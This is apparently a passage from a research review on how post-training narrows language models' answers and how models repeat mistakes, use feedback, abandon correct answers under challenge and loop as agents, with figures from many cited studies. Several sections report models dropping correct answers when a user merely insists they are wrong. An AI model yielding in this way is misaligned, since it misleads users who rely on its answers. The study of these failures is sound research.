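RL-Zero kept most of its variety, but the versions tested solved only 50% to 61% of the GSM8K math problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for the final Think model. Some of the extra variety therefore consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 57% to 64% of the loss of variety in mathematics remained, but less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Most of the apparent narrowing on HumanEval came from the model making fewer errors.

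Other models show different patterns. Jang and colleagues measured how far the answers of OLMo 2, an earlier model family, were from distributions specified in the prompt. They used total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. It rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR, so the match worsened at every stage, including reinforcement learning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. For between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the answers given after tuning all had the same meaning.

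Raters' typicality bias cannot be the only cause of the loss, because the Think line lost most of its variety before any preference tuning. Jang and colleagues also found a large loss in a Mistral model whose developers describe only supervised fine-tuning. The bias could still contribute during preference tuning, and it could enter earlier if the example replies used for supervised fine-tuning come from models that were already preference-tuned.

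Jang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of tuning by changing a model's weights directly. They took the difference between the weights of a tuned model and its base model, then added different amounts of it to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance from the requested distribution was 0.20 with none of the difference added, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125% of it. The Coder version of the base model, which had further training on ordinary text and code, scored 0.17. It is therefore unlikely that every kind of additional training narrows a model's answers in this way, but the experiment doesn't show which part of instruction tuning is responsible.

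### Different words for the same answer

Post-training can reduce variety in meaning without reducing variety in wording. In the story-writing task that Karouzos and colleagues used, the Think line's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The model would have seemed more varied to someone counting only verbatim repeats.

In a retry, the same pattern would lead a model to try the same approach again. Measures of meaning detect such repeats better than exact matching does, but they can give very similar scores to a correct program and a nearly identical wrong one. Karouzos and colleagues measured only the final answers, so their results don't show whether the Think models also reasoned in fewer ways.

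Switching off the Think models' written reasoning did not restore variety in their final answers, and it lowered accuracy by 8 to 32 points on most of the tasks with checkable answers. The researchers conclude that the narrowing comes from the models' weights, not the format of the reply. This suggests that switching off reasoning does not make a model's next answer more likely to differ from its last.

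### Tuned models that vary more than people do

Some tuned models give answers that are too varied. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared four small tuned models with people, using a ratio of collision probabilities. A collision probability is the chance that two answers match, so a ratio above one means the model's answers are less varied than people's, and a ratio below one means they are more varied.

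On three large opinion surveys, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth model's was close to one. Exact matches between programs are very rare, so for programs the researchers used the average structural similarity between two programs instead. These ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models wrote programs that were more alike than people's, while both Qwen models' programs were less alike.

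The comparison is with people, not with the base models, so even the Qwen models may have lost variety during tuning. The human programs had all passed their tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of the models' extra variety may be errors. The results still show that a tuned model doesn't have to give narrow answers on every task. Further SFT on enough human answers brought all four models close to the human level of variety, whether they started above or below it. Three of the models had given survey answers that were too concentrated, so SFT can widen a model's answers when the examples are varied enough.

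An early study found that the effect depends on the task. According to Skobelev and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues reported in 2023 that preference tuning made a model's summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change the variety of its responses to general instructions.

### Winner-takes-all dynamics in RLVR

RLVR can narrow a model's answers even though it uses no human raters. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) studies problems with several correct solutions, such as colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. The checking program rewards every correct solution equally, but the model learns from its own attempts, so it practises its most common solution most often.

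Their analysis treats each possible answer as having a separate score, which the model converts into a probability. Let P be the total probability of all correct answers. On average, training changes the score of an answer with probability p in proportion to

p(1 − P) if the answer is correct, and −pP if it is wrong

Suppose there are two correct answers, A and B, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and two wrong ones, C and D, also with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. P is 0.5. After one step of size one, the scores of A and B rise by 0.15 and 0.10, and those of C and D fall by the same amounts. The new probabilities are about 0.35 for A, 0.22 for B, 0.26 for C and 0.18 for D.

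A was more likely than B at the start, and the gap has grown, although both earn the same reward. As this repeats, A's share of the correct answers approaches 100% in the idealised model. B also becomes harder to recover as it gets rarer. If the language model makes 16 attempts at a problem in each round of training, a solution with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of rounds. At 0.1%, it appears in fewer than 2%, so the language model has little chance to learn from it.

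The experiments are consistent with this prediction. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with three versions of RLVR on five kinds of problem and measured how often two correct answers used different solutions. Variety fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. In the Python tasks, before RLVR, the model found more than one solution to 73 of 128 new problems. After training with one version of RLVR, it did so for only 22.

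Leading commercial models also repeat their solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol made eight attempts at each of 128 difficult colouring problems. All 1,024 answers were correct, but it found an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. Two of its answers to the same problem matched 95% of the time, compared with about 19% if it had chosen evenly among the valid solutions. Even 512 attempts per problem left many known solutions unfound. The researchers could not compare the commercial models with earlier versions, so these figures do not measure how much of the repetition came from RLVR.

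These measurements all concern correct answers, and the same process might not make a model repeat wrong ones. In the example, C's share of the wrong answers fell from 60% to 59%, because training lowers the probability of the most common wrong answer fastest. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model learns nothing from that group under common versions of RLVR, because they compare each reward with the group's average and all the rewards are zero. Repeated mistakes on unsolved problems would therefore have to come from habits the model learned on other problems. This is plausible, since the same weights produce all of its answers, but the idealised model leaves it out because it gives each answer its own score.

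### Distinct answers in actual retries

Most of these studies use independent samples, so they show how likely a model is to repeat itself if it ignores the earlier conversation. Liu and colleagues measured repetition in retries. They told models to retry a problem after each wrong answer and calculated the share of answers that had not appeared earlier in the conversation. They tested published models before and after single-turn reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each training question only once. The table shows four comparisons, each with a different training method.

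| Model size (parameters) | Training method | Distinct answers before | Distinct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | DAPO | 78.0% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | PPO | 57.6% | 51.7% |
| 1.5 billion | Dr. GRPO | 38.0% | 15.4% |
| 0.5 billion | GRPO | 34.0% | 24.3% |

The share fell in every pair in the table, by 6 to 23 points. Reinforcement learning increased an existing tendency, since the smaller models were already repeating well over half of their answers before it. The table can't show which training method causes the most repetition, because the models differ in size and earlier training.

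Liu and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on single mathematics questions. This is the model that gave the same answer five times on about 70% of the problems it never solved. The researchers give no corresponding figure for the model before this training, so the 70% doesn't show how much the training contributed. Repetition is also most likely on problems that a model fails five times, since a model that keeps changing its answer has more chances to find the right one.

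In one of their examples, a puzzle gives each letter of the alphabet a value from a repeating pattern with one unknown number, X, and asks for X, given the total value of the word "numeric". Before reinforcement learning, the model revised how it matched letters to the pattern and tried new values of X, but never solved the puzzle. After single-turn training, a model set up the equation X − 3 = −1 on its first attempt and then repeated the same reasoning and answer in all four retries. Some of the variety in the table may also come from poor guesses, as it did in this example before training.

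Results on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, also indicate how common repetition is. Each question has four options, so a model that never repeated a wrong option would find the right one by its fourth attempt. After single-turn training on mathematics, five small models failed to find it within five attempts on 27% to 56% of the questions. Unless some replies gave no valid option, each of these failures must include a repeated wrong answer. The training had mixed effects on success within five attempts, which fell from 75.2% to 66.8% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and also fell for the 1.5-billion-parameter one, but rose for the other three models.

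Liu and colleagues attribute the repetition to concentrated answers, which make two draws more likely to agree. Their retry measurements are consistent with this, but the failed answers also stayed in the context, where the model could copy them. Reinforcement learning might have concentrated the model's answers, made it more likely to copy its earlier ones, or made it less responsive to "try again". To separate these effects, a researcher could compare retries with fresh attempts at the same failed problems, without the failed answers in context, using the same model before and after training. Concentration would be enough to explain an equal rise in repetition in both, while a rise only in the retries would have to come from how the trained model uses its context.

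## Benchmarks that tell the model it is wrong and ask again

In an ordinary retry, the model's tendency to favor a few answers, the failed attempt in its context and the feedback all affect the next answer. Benchmarks that challenge an answer and ask again measure the combined effect of all three. They show how often models recover from a mistake, but rarely which of these causes is responsible when a model fails to recover.

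### Early claims about self-correction

Two papers from 2023 made self-correction popular. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan and colleagues had a model write an answer, criticise it and then revise it. In *Reflexion*, Shinn and colleagues had an agent write a note about each failure and added the note to the context of its next attempt. Both papers reported gains without changing the model's weights.

Later that year, Huang and colleagues pointed out that some of the reported gains in reasoning depended on experimenters using the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. A model in such an experiment can't change a right answer to a wrong one, so its accuracy can't fall. When Huang and colleagues asked models to review their reasoning without this help, accuracy usually went down.

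*MINT*, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues also published in 2023, gave models several turns with software tools and written feedback. Most models improved with both, but supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning generally made models worse at using the extra turns. We would expect this if tuning narrows the range of answers a model gives, although MINT did not count repeated mistakes.

### Doubt without an explanation

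A question such as "Are you sure?" gives a model very little information. Lachenmaier and colleagues asked five models this after each of their answers to about 5,100 short mathematics problems, roughly half of which lacked the details needed to solve them. They also tried naming the model's answer in the question, and suggesting 36 instead. For the unanswerable problems, they counted a reply as correct if the model declined to give a number.

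The table shows the range across the three kinds of challenge. The first two columns of figures cover wrong answers to unanswerable problems, and the last covers correct answers to answerable ones.

| Model | Wrong answers repeated | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73–77% | about 5–10% | 99% |
| Phi-4 | 77–92% | about 5–10% | 97–100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43–48% | 34–46% (13% after "36") | 98% |
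| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 44–51% | 45–52% | 57–69% |
| Mistral-7B | about 40% (fewer after "36") | about 20–30% | 63–92% |

The remaining replies to the unanswerable problems gave new wrong answers, which were most common when the user suggested 36 (56% of Mistral's replies and 39% of Claude's).

The models made few mistakes on the answerable problems, so the repair rates there are less certain. Claude got about 50 wrong. It repeated 57% to 59% of those answers, corrected 12% to 24% and replaced 20% to 29% with new errors. GPT-4o and Phi-4 repeated 72% to 82% of their wrong answers, while the DeepSeek model corrected 62% to 70% of its own.

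Repeating an answer after "Are you sure?" is often sensible. GPT-4o was right on 97% of the answerable problems, so it rarely needed to change its answer. On the unanswerable ones, it was wrong 59% of the time but kept its answer almost as often. According to a simple text classifier, about 60% of GPT-4o's wrong first answers to these problems mentioned that something was wrong, as did 70% of Claude's, but they still gave a number.

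### Pass-or-fail clues

Some feedback is reliable, but the model has to work out what it means. *TurnBench-MS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the board game Turing Machine, in which a player looks for a three-digit code made of the digits 1 to 5. Four to six "verifiers" each test a proposed code against one hidden rule. In each round, the player proposes a code, shows it to up to three verifiers and learns only whether it passes each test.

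For example, one verifier compares the second digit with the third. The player knows that the rule requires the second digit to be smaller, equal or larger, but not which. If 2-4-3 fails, "larger" is impossible. A model that then concludes "smaller" is guessing, because "equal" is still possible. If 1-3-3 then passes, the rule must be "equal", and the model has enough information to correct itself, although no message tells it that its conclusion was wrong.

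The models wrote out their reasoning, and a second model compared each conclusion about a verifier with the true rule. After a first wrong conclusion, about 65% to 70% of conclusions in the next round were still wrong. This share rose with each further round, approaching 100% by the fifth.

Each percentage covers only the cases that were still wrong one round earlier, so a high percentage does not mean that nearly all mistakes last five rounds. The selection effect could also explain part of the rise.

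Between 53% and 99% of first errors persisted, depending on the model, but many of these were neglected rather than repeated. DeepSeek-R1 left 93% of its errors uncorrected, but in 86% of cases it ended without drawing another conclusion about that verifier. Some of these gaps may come from the software that extracted conclusions from the reasoning, which missed about 14% of them in a manual check. Repetition was more common in Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model, where 39% of first errors were followed by another wrong conclusion the next time.

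Models won far less often when an error went uncorrected. OpenAI's o4-mini won 32% of the games in which an error persisted and 88% of the others. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 13% and 95%. The wrong conclusions stayed in the context, and the researchers never removed them for comparison, so it is unclear whether context contamination made the errors persist.

### Test results from failed programs

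Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, studied programming, where the model can see how its code failed. They gave 18 models one attempt at each HumanEval problem and up to five rounds of debugging. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

E(t) = E₀ e^(−λt)

E₀ is the success rate on the first attempt, and λ is the speed of the decline. E(t) works out as the share of the still-unsolved problems that round *t* solves. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B solved 45.7% of the problems on the first attempt and had a λ of 0.47. The curve predicts that debugging solves 28% of the remaining problems in the first round, 18% in the second and 11% in the third. It predicts a final score of about 75% after five rounds, and the model actually reached 74.4%.

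Adnan and Kuhn conclude that most models lose 60% to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. The curve alone doesn't show this, because the selection effect would make E(t) fall even if a model's ability stayed the same. The decline is also not universal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 93.9% of the problems on the first attempt and the rest within about two attempts, so there was no curve to fit.

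Their restarts provide better evidence. For nine models, they deleted the history at a point chosen from the model's own curve and kept the total at six attempts. When they restarted at the point where E(t) was predicted to have halved, seven models solved more problems than with continuous debugging, and the other two each solved one fewer. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 72.6% to 82.3%, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 from 84.1% to 92.1%. Restarting later, after a predicted fall of 80%, helped all nine, though some gains were very small.

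These gains suggest context contamination, at least in these mostly small models. Selection cannot explain them, since each model had the same problems and the same number of attempts with and without a restart, and concentrated answers can't easily explain them either. Adnan and Kuhn didn't measure how similar the programs were, so the failed code could have led to new errors as well as repeated ones.

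### Guidance from someone who knows the answer

An error message shows that a program failed, but the model still has to find the cause. *FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made this much easier by giving models an explanation of their mistakes. It tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, on nine sets of problems. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained where the model had gone wrong, using the correct answer, the history of attempts and, where one existed, a full worked solution. Software blanked out the final answer if the explanation contained it. Each model could make up to ten attempts per problem.

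The researchers also tested two weaker kinds of feedback. One said only that the answer was incorrect. In the other, the model being tested saw the answer key and wrote its own feedback, again without revealing the answer.

Better feedback helped considerably. Llama 4 Maverick solved 47% of the 2024 AIME problems when told only that its answers were wrong, and 73% when given explanations from GPT-4.1 mini. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, the same change raised its score from 86% to 96.5%.

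The GPQA scores also imply a lot of repetition. As on MMLU, each question has four options, so if a model names an option in every reply and fails ten times, at least seven of its answers must be repeats. When told only that its answer was wrong, Maverick failed ten times on about 14% of the questions. The researchers found that models often stuck to one or two options across the multiple-choice tasks instead of working through the list.

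Even with the best feedback, the models stopped improving too soon. For each task, the researchers estimated the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the feedback correctly, allowing for some of the feedback being faulty. The best models ended 15 to 25 points below this ceiling on the AIME problems and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds.

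The researchers had o4-mini classify the cause of failure for each problem that Claude never solved. It attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to Claude not following good feedback, depending on the task and the version of Claude. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. The AIME figure of 100% is based on very few cases.

Some of this resistance may have been reasonable. One question was which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution. Llama 4 Scout chose wheat, citing Norman Borlaug's high-yielding varieties. The feedback hinted at an earlier crop without naming it or giving evidence, and Scout answered wheat again. The feedback gave Scout little reason to abandon a defensible answer, though the researchers present the repeated answer as resistance to feedback. For tasks like this one, GPT-4.1 mini had only the answer key to work from, with no worked solution.

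### Explanations that the researchers tested

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues examined several possible causes of the shortfall. Models were no more resistant to feedback on questions about well-known subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views. The number of reasoning steps in a problem also made little difference. Different models got stuck on different questions, so a shared set of unusually hard or badly written questions cannot be the main cause.

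They also argue that overconfidence doesn't cause the failures. On multiplications of two five-digit numbers, a model's confidence in its first answer, measured as the average probability of the tokens in the whole reply, did not predict whether it would eventually succeed. But the model's answers could still be concentrated on a few results, because this average doesn't measure that. A model can be sure of almost every token in a long calculation and still reach a different result each time.

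Raising the temperature with each retry made the answers more varied but barely improved accuracy. The researchers then had the models write 25 answers per retry, discarded any whose final answer had already failed, and picked one of the rest at random. This improved accuracy on both multiple-choice and open questions, which is indirect evidence that repetition was part of the problem. But the scores still fell short of the ceiling, so the models must also have made new mistakes or had no correct answer among the 25.

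All the failed attempts stayed in the context along with the feedback. The experiment had no version that kept the feedback but removed the attempts, so it can't show how much of the shortfall came from context contamination.

### How much feedback helps

A model can benefit greatly from feedback even if it falls short of a ceiling. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) compared revisions of the same faulty answer made with and without a user's comments. Revisions made with the comments resolved the fault 9 to 35 percentage points more often.

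For the controlled part of the study, the researchers took OpenAI's o3's answers to 500 difficult requests and had another model plant an error in each. One error changed a database command that deletes inactive users into one that deletes all users. The researchers tested three kinds of feedback: instructions for fixing the error, a description of the problem without the fix, and a statement only that something was wrong. The next table shows how often two models removed the error. The results for the last two kinds of feedback come from a subset of the requests.

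| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

On the full set, Qwen3-8B went from 42.7% without feedback to 77.9% with the fix. The stronger model found most of the errors by itself, so it had less to gain.

The researchers also extracted complaints from real conversations. Using these complaints raised Gemini's success rate from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%. These figures are less reliable, because human annotators often disagreed with the model's judgments of whether a revision addressed the complaint. Agreement was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

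The study may also explain why earlier work found feedback unhelpful. When only the revision made with feedback fixed a real user's problem, a model acting as judge preferred that revision in just 34% of Gemini's cases and 54% of Qwen's. The judge tended to reward improvements in style, so a benchmark that relies on such a judge could miss a successful correction.

This is good evidence that models can use feedback, but the test was easier than most retries. The planted errors were small changes to otherwise good answers, which o3, not the reviser, had written. The reviser did not have to give up a mistaken approach of its own, and it had to revise the answer only once. Even so, Qwen3-8B failed to make about a fifth of the corrections when the user told it exactly what to do.

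### Recovery from a premature answer

A model may also need to abandon an answer that nobody has told it is wrong. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues split complete requests into pieces and revealed them one turn at a time, and performance fell by about 30%. They argue that models guess at the missing details, answer too early and then keep relying on their guesses after the user supplies the real details.

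For example, a user might ask for a program that sorts names and mention two turns later that it must ignore capitalization. The original program was a reasonable response to the first message, so a model that keeps its structure is not repeating a rejected answer. The benchmark is still useful evidence about context contamination, because the model has to overcome the influence of its own earlier work.

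*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that models can do the tasks but misread what the user wants. They learned from training that a helpful assistant answers at once, so they fill gaps in the request with what an average user would probably mean. A model may also take the user's next message as approval of its guess when the user meant it as a correction.

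Newer models also scored lower in these tests when they received a request one piece at a time instead of all at once. Averaged over four kinds of task, GPT-5.2's score fell from about 91% to 48.5%, and the score of DeepSeek-V3.2, a reasoning model, fell from 94.7% to 60.8%.

The researchers then added a "mediator", another model that rewrites the conversation as a single complete request, following rules drawn from earlier pairs of failed and successful conversations. With the mediator, GPT-5.2 reached 72.6% and DeepSeek 81.9%. GPT-4o mini's score rose from 53.6% to 73.9% with the mediator, but only to 54.7% with a plain summary of the conversation.

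These gains are equally consistent with misread intent and context contamination. The assistant receives only the rewritten request, so its own premature answers are no longer in its context. One of the mediator's rules also requires it to take details only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to give the assistant the rewritten request and keep its old answers in the context.

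Their theoretical argument is also weaker than it looks. They say larger models can't solve the problem because the conversation lacks information about what the user wants. But the user has supplied every piece of the request by the last turn, and the mediator can reconstruct much of it from the same conversation.

### Giving up correct answers

Models also make the opposite mistake and abandon a correct answer when someone challenges it. *TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025) challenged three small models up to seven times in a row. A simulated user questioned the answer, criticised it, cited other people's opinions or stated a wrong answer as fact.

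On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with up to ten options, Llama 3.1 8B was right 29% of the time after one critical message and 5% after seven. Random guessing would score higher than 5%, so the pressure must have driven the model away from correct answers rather than making it change at random. Telling the model not to agree just because the user had said something made almost no difference.

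When tested on the same questions, a Claude Haiku model changed up to 50% of its initially wrong answers at a given follow-up, compared with about 10% of its initially correct ones. It therefore had some ability to tell them apart. But if it changed 10% of its remaining correct answers in every round and never returned to them, it would have lost more than half of its correct answers after seven rounds.

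*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) tested simpler challenges, sending "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" nine times in a row, whether or not the answer was correct. On MathQA, a set of mathematics questions, "You are wrong" lowered GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy from 31.5% to a low of 19.1%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 41.0% to 29.1%. When the researchers repeated the question to Gemini without a challenge, its accuracy varied by less than three points, so the loss came from the challenge rather than the repetition.

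Models still lost accuracy when "You are wrong" came with a new wording of the same problem. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 80.4% to 50.0% on MathQA within five follow-ups. GPT-4o fell less, from 89.5% to 84.1% on MMLU.

### How one model can show both failures

It may seem odd that the same model can repeat a mistake after a correction and drop a right answer after a challenge. He and colleagues describe accuracy with two separate probabilities, which makes this easier to understand. Let *d* be the chance that a correct answer becomes wrong in the next round, and *c* the chance that a wrong one becomes correct. If the current accuracy is *a*, the next round's accuracy is

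a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c

and over many rounds it settles at c / (c + d).

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. A user then challenges every answer. The model changes 10% of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, and a third of the changed wrong answers become correct. It loses 80 correct answers and gains 33, so its accuracy drops from 80% to about 75%. Of the other 167 answers that were wrong at first, it repeats 100 and replaces 67 with different wrong answers. If the user kept challenging every answer and these rates stayed the same, accuracy would eventually settle at 62.5%.

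This model repeats half of its mistakes, but it also abandons enough correct answers to lower its overall accuracy. It starts with many more correct answers than wrong ones, so it loses more by changing a small share of the correct ones than it gains by fixing a larger share of its mistakes. He and colleagues found an exception on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where GPT-4.1 nano started at about 10% accuracy and gained around two points after being told it was wrong. It had few correct answers to lose, and even random changes sometimes replaced a wrong answer with the right one.

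The two-probability model tracked average accuracy well, usually to within four points at the end of the conversation. But it assumes that *c* and *d* are the same for every question, which is unlikely. A language model that gives nearly all its probability to one answer will tend to repeat it, while one that splits its probability between two answers may switch after even mild criticism. The same test can contain both kinds of question, so a language model can keep its answers on some questions and readily change them on others. Experiments by Kumaran and colleagues add another reason for this mixed behavior, since models gave too much weight to criticism but also tended to keep an answer that was still visible to them.

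How much each failure lowers a model's score depends on which answers the user challenges. In the tests by Lachenmaier and colleagues, the DeepSeek model was right on 95% of the answerable problems but gave up 31% to 43% of those correct answers when challenged. This lowered its score by 29 to 41 points, while its corrections could add at most 3.5. If the user had challenged only wrong answers, as a program's tests do, the model would have lost no points by changing its answers so readily. GPT-4o lost less than one point when the user challenged every answer, but it would have gained almost nothing if the user had challenged only the wrong ones.

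### Repeated edits without any feedback

Models can show both failures even when nobody challenges them. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) repeatedly asked two small models to review 800 short C++ programs. They told the models that each program might or might not contain bugs. In each round, the model received only the current version of the program, without test results or a record of earlier edits.

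When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started with a faulty program, used greedy decoding and could make only one small edit at a time, it had a 2.3% chance per round of repairing the program and a 26% chance of breaking it again once it worked. When it rewrote the whole file instead, the chances were 10% and 7%. Small edits also led to many more cycles, in which the model kept making and undoing the same changes.

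In one cycle, the model changed `l - k + 1` to `l - k` on the grounds that the first version miscounted the length of a piece of text. In the next round, it put the `+ 1` back for the opposite reason. Context contamination can't explain this, because the earlier edit was no longer in the context. With greedy decoding, a model that returns to an earlier version of a program will make the same edit again, so the cycle never ends.

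The experiment shows that a loop can arise without a history of failed attempts. The model was never told of a failure, so the experiment doesn't test how it responds to one. The researchers also found a pattern in the internal states of the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, that was associated with judging code to be buggy. When they shifted the states away from this pattern, the model stopped editing altogether, which preserved every correct program but left all the faulty ones unrepaired.

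## Observations of agents and assistants at work

Logs of agents at work record mistakes the agents made themselves, often during much longer tasks than those in experiments with planted failures. In those experiments, researchers choose the mistake, as Xiao and Yu did when they wrote dead-end searches into agents' histories. Logs can show how often agents get stuck and how often they recover, but rarely why, because they contain no second version of the same run without the failed attempt.

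A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, complained on its forum that an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 looped in the current chat but worked in a new one (*Looping behaviour*, 2026). The reply was that this is a known issue, especially with long contexts or large files. The complaint alone can't show whether the agent looped because of the earlier failures, the length of the chat or chance.

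### How researchers define a loop

*Wink* (2026), a study of coding agents, bases its definition of a loop on runs that users had marked "Dislike". The signs include three or more similar tool calls in a row and repeated edits to the same file. These are easy to check, but they also appear in useful work, since programmers often edit one file many times. Reading the same thing twice is normal too. In the runs that *SWE-Trail* (2026) collected for training coding agents, about 7 of every 40 actions were repeated reads.

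An agent can also get stuck without repeating a wrong answer. *Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?* (2026) describes an agent that had all the relevant code in view. It spent 121 steps rereading and searching parts of that code and never wrote a fix.

*TIDE* (2026), a method for analysing agents' logs, defines loops more strictly. A cycle is a series of actions that returns the environment to an earlier state, and a loop is the same cycle repeated immediately afterwards. The *loop ratio* is the share of all actions that belong to loops. Suppose an agent in a maze walks into a wall six times in a row during a 20-move game. The first collision is a cycle and the other five are loops, so the ratio is 25%. An agent that retraces its steps once and then tries another route has a ratio of zero.

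The pseudocode in the paper is stricter than this definition. It updates its record of the last cycle every time the agent returns to any earlier state, so it would miss an agent that steps back and forth between two squares and would count only single actions that change nothing. If the software works the same way, the published ratios are too low.

*LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) counts a loop whenever an agent visits any page twice, even if the agent is sensibly backtracking. Its figures will therefore be much higher than loop ratios for the same behaviour.

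### Loop ratios in simulated tasks

*TIDE* reports loop ratios for 17 models in five environments. The agents solve Sudoku puzzles, rearrange stacks of blocks (BlocksWorld), cross a grid with holes in it (FrozenLake), do household chores in a text-based world (AlfWorld) and look for products in a simulated shop (WebShop). The table gives the percentage of actions in loops for nine of the model versions.

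| Model | Sudoku | BlocksWorld | FrozenLake | AlfWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 15.7 | 51.0 | 63.3 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 22.5 | 15.8 | 32.0 | 0.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 34.3 | 28.5 | 9.8 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 4.2 | 1.0 | 37.7 | 0.5 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 2.2 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.7 | 0.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
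| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Larger models usually looped less. The paper describes this trend as consistent within each model family, but in FrozenLake the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Instruct model looped more than the 4-billion-parameter one. Writing out reasoning, as the "Thinking" versions do, had mixed effects. It reduced the smaller Qwen model's loops in FrozenLake and WebShop but increased them in BlocksWorld and Sudoku.

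Agents can also fail without looping. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a loop ratio of 0.0% in WebShop but completed only 41% of the tasks. A wrong purchase ends a WebShop task, so an agent can fail there before it can retry.

In FrozenLake, agents made the least progress in the games with high loop ratios. The paper measures progress by averaging, over all the allowed steps, the share of tasks that an agent has solved by each step. An agent that solves 60% of its tasks early scores higher than one that solves the same share near the end. The paper concludes that a low loop ratio is necessary for good progress, though not sufficient. The correlation doesn't show that loops caused the poor results, because an agent stops once it solves a task, and one that hasn't solved it keeps going and has more steps in which to loop.

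The models were also more certain during loops, when their probabilities over possible actions had lower entropy than on other steps. The paper attributes this to overconfidence. Concentrated answers could explain the lower entropy, but context contamination would also produce it. When Nam and colleagues planted the same wrong answer ten times, the entropy of one model's answers fell to zero.

In a controlled comparison relevant to contamination, *TIDE* ran each agent with its full history and again with only the task and the current observation. In FrozenLake, where the current observation contains everything the agent needs, removing the history improved the progress scores of 7 of the 17 models, by 21.9 points for Phi-4-reasoning and at most 5.5 for the other six. In BlocksWorld, however, removing the history lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by 35.5 points.

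The comparison removes successful moves along with failed ones, so it measures the net value of the whole history. A history can also help an agent leave a loop, because an agent without a history receives the same input every time it returns to the same square.

### Looping and recovery in a Wikipedia game

Ziomek and colleagues had models play a game of getting from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. At each step, the model received the titles of the current page, the target page and the pages it had visited, along with up to 50 links to choose from. It had 30 steps to reach the target. The shortest route took 3 or 4 steps in easy games, 5 or 6 in medium ones and 7 or 8 in hard ones.

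The researchers measured how often a model looped separately from how often it recovered, which means that it reached the target despite having looped.

| Model and difficulty | Games with a loop | Share of those games solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, easy | 13% | 62% |
| Kimi K2, medium | 73% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, medium | 73% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, hard | 86% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, hard | 92% | 12% |

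(The main text gives Claude's recovery rate as 1%, but only the appendix's figure of 12% fits its overall success rate of 18% on hard games.)

Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B looped equally often on medium games, but Kimi recovered much more often. Recovery became much rarer as the games got harder. In hard games, Kimi visited its most-visited page 6.2 times on average, and the small model GPT-5 Nano visited its own 7.1 times. This much revisiting is difficult to explain as sensible backtracking.

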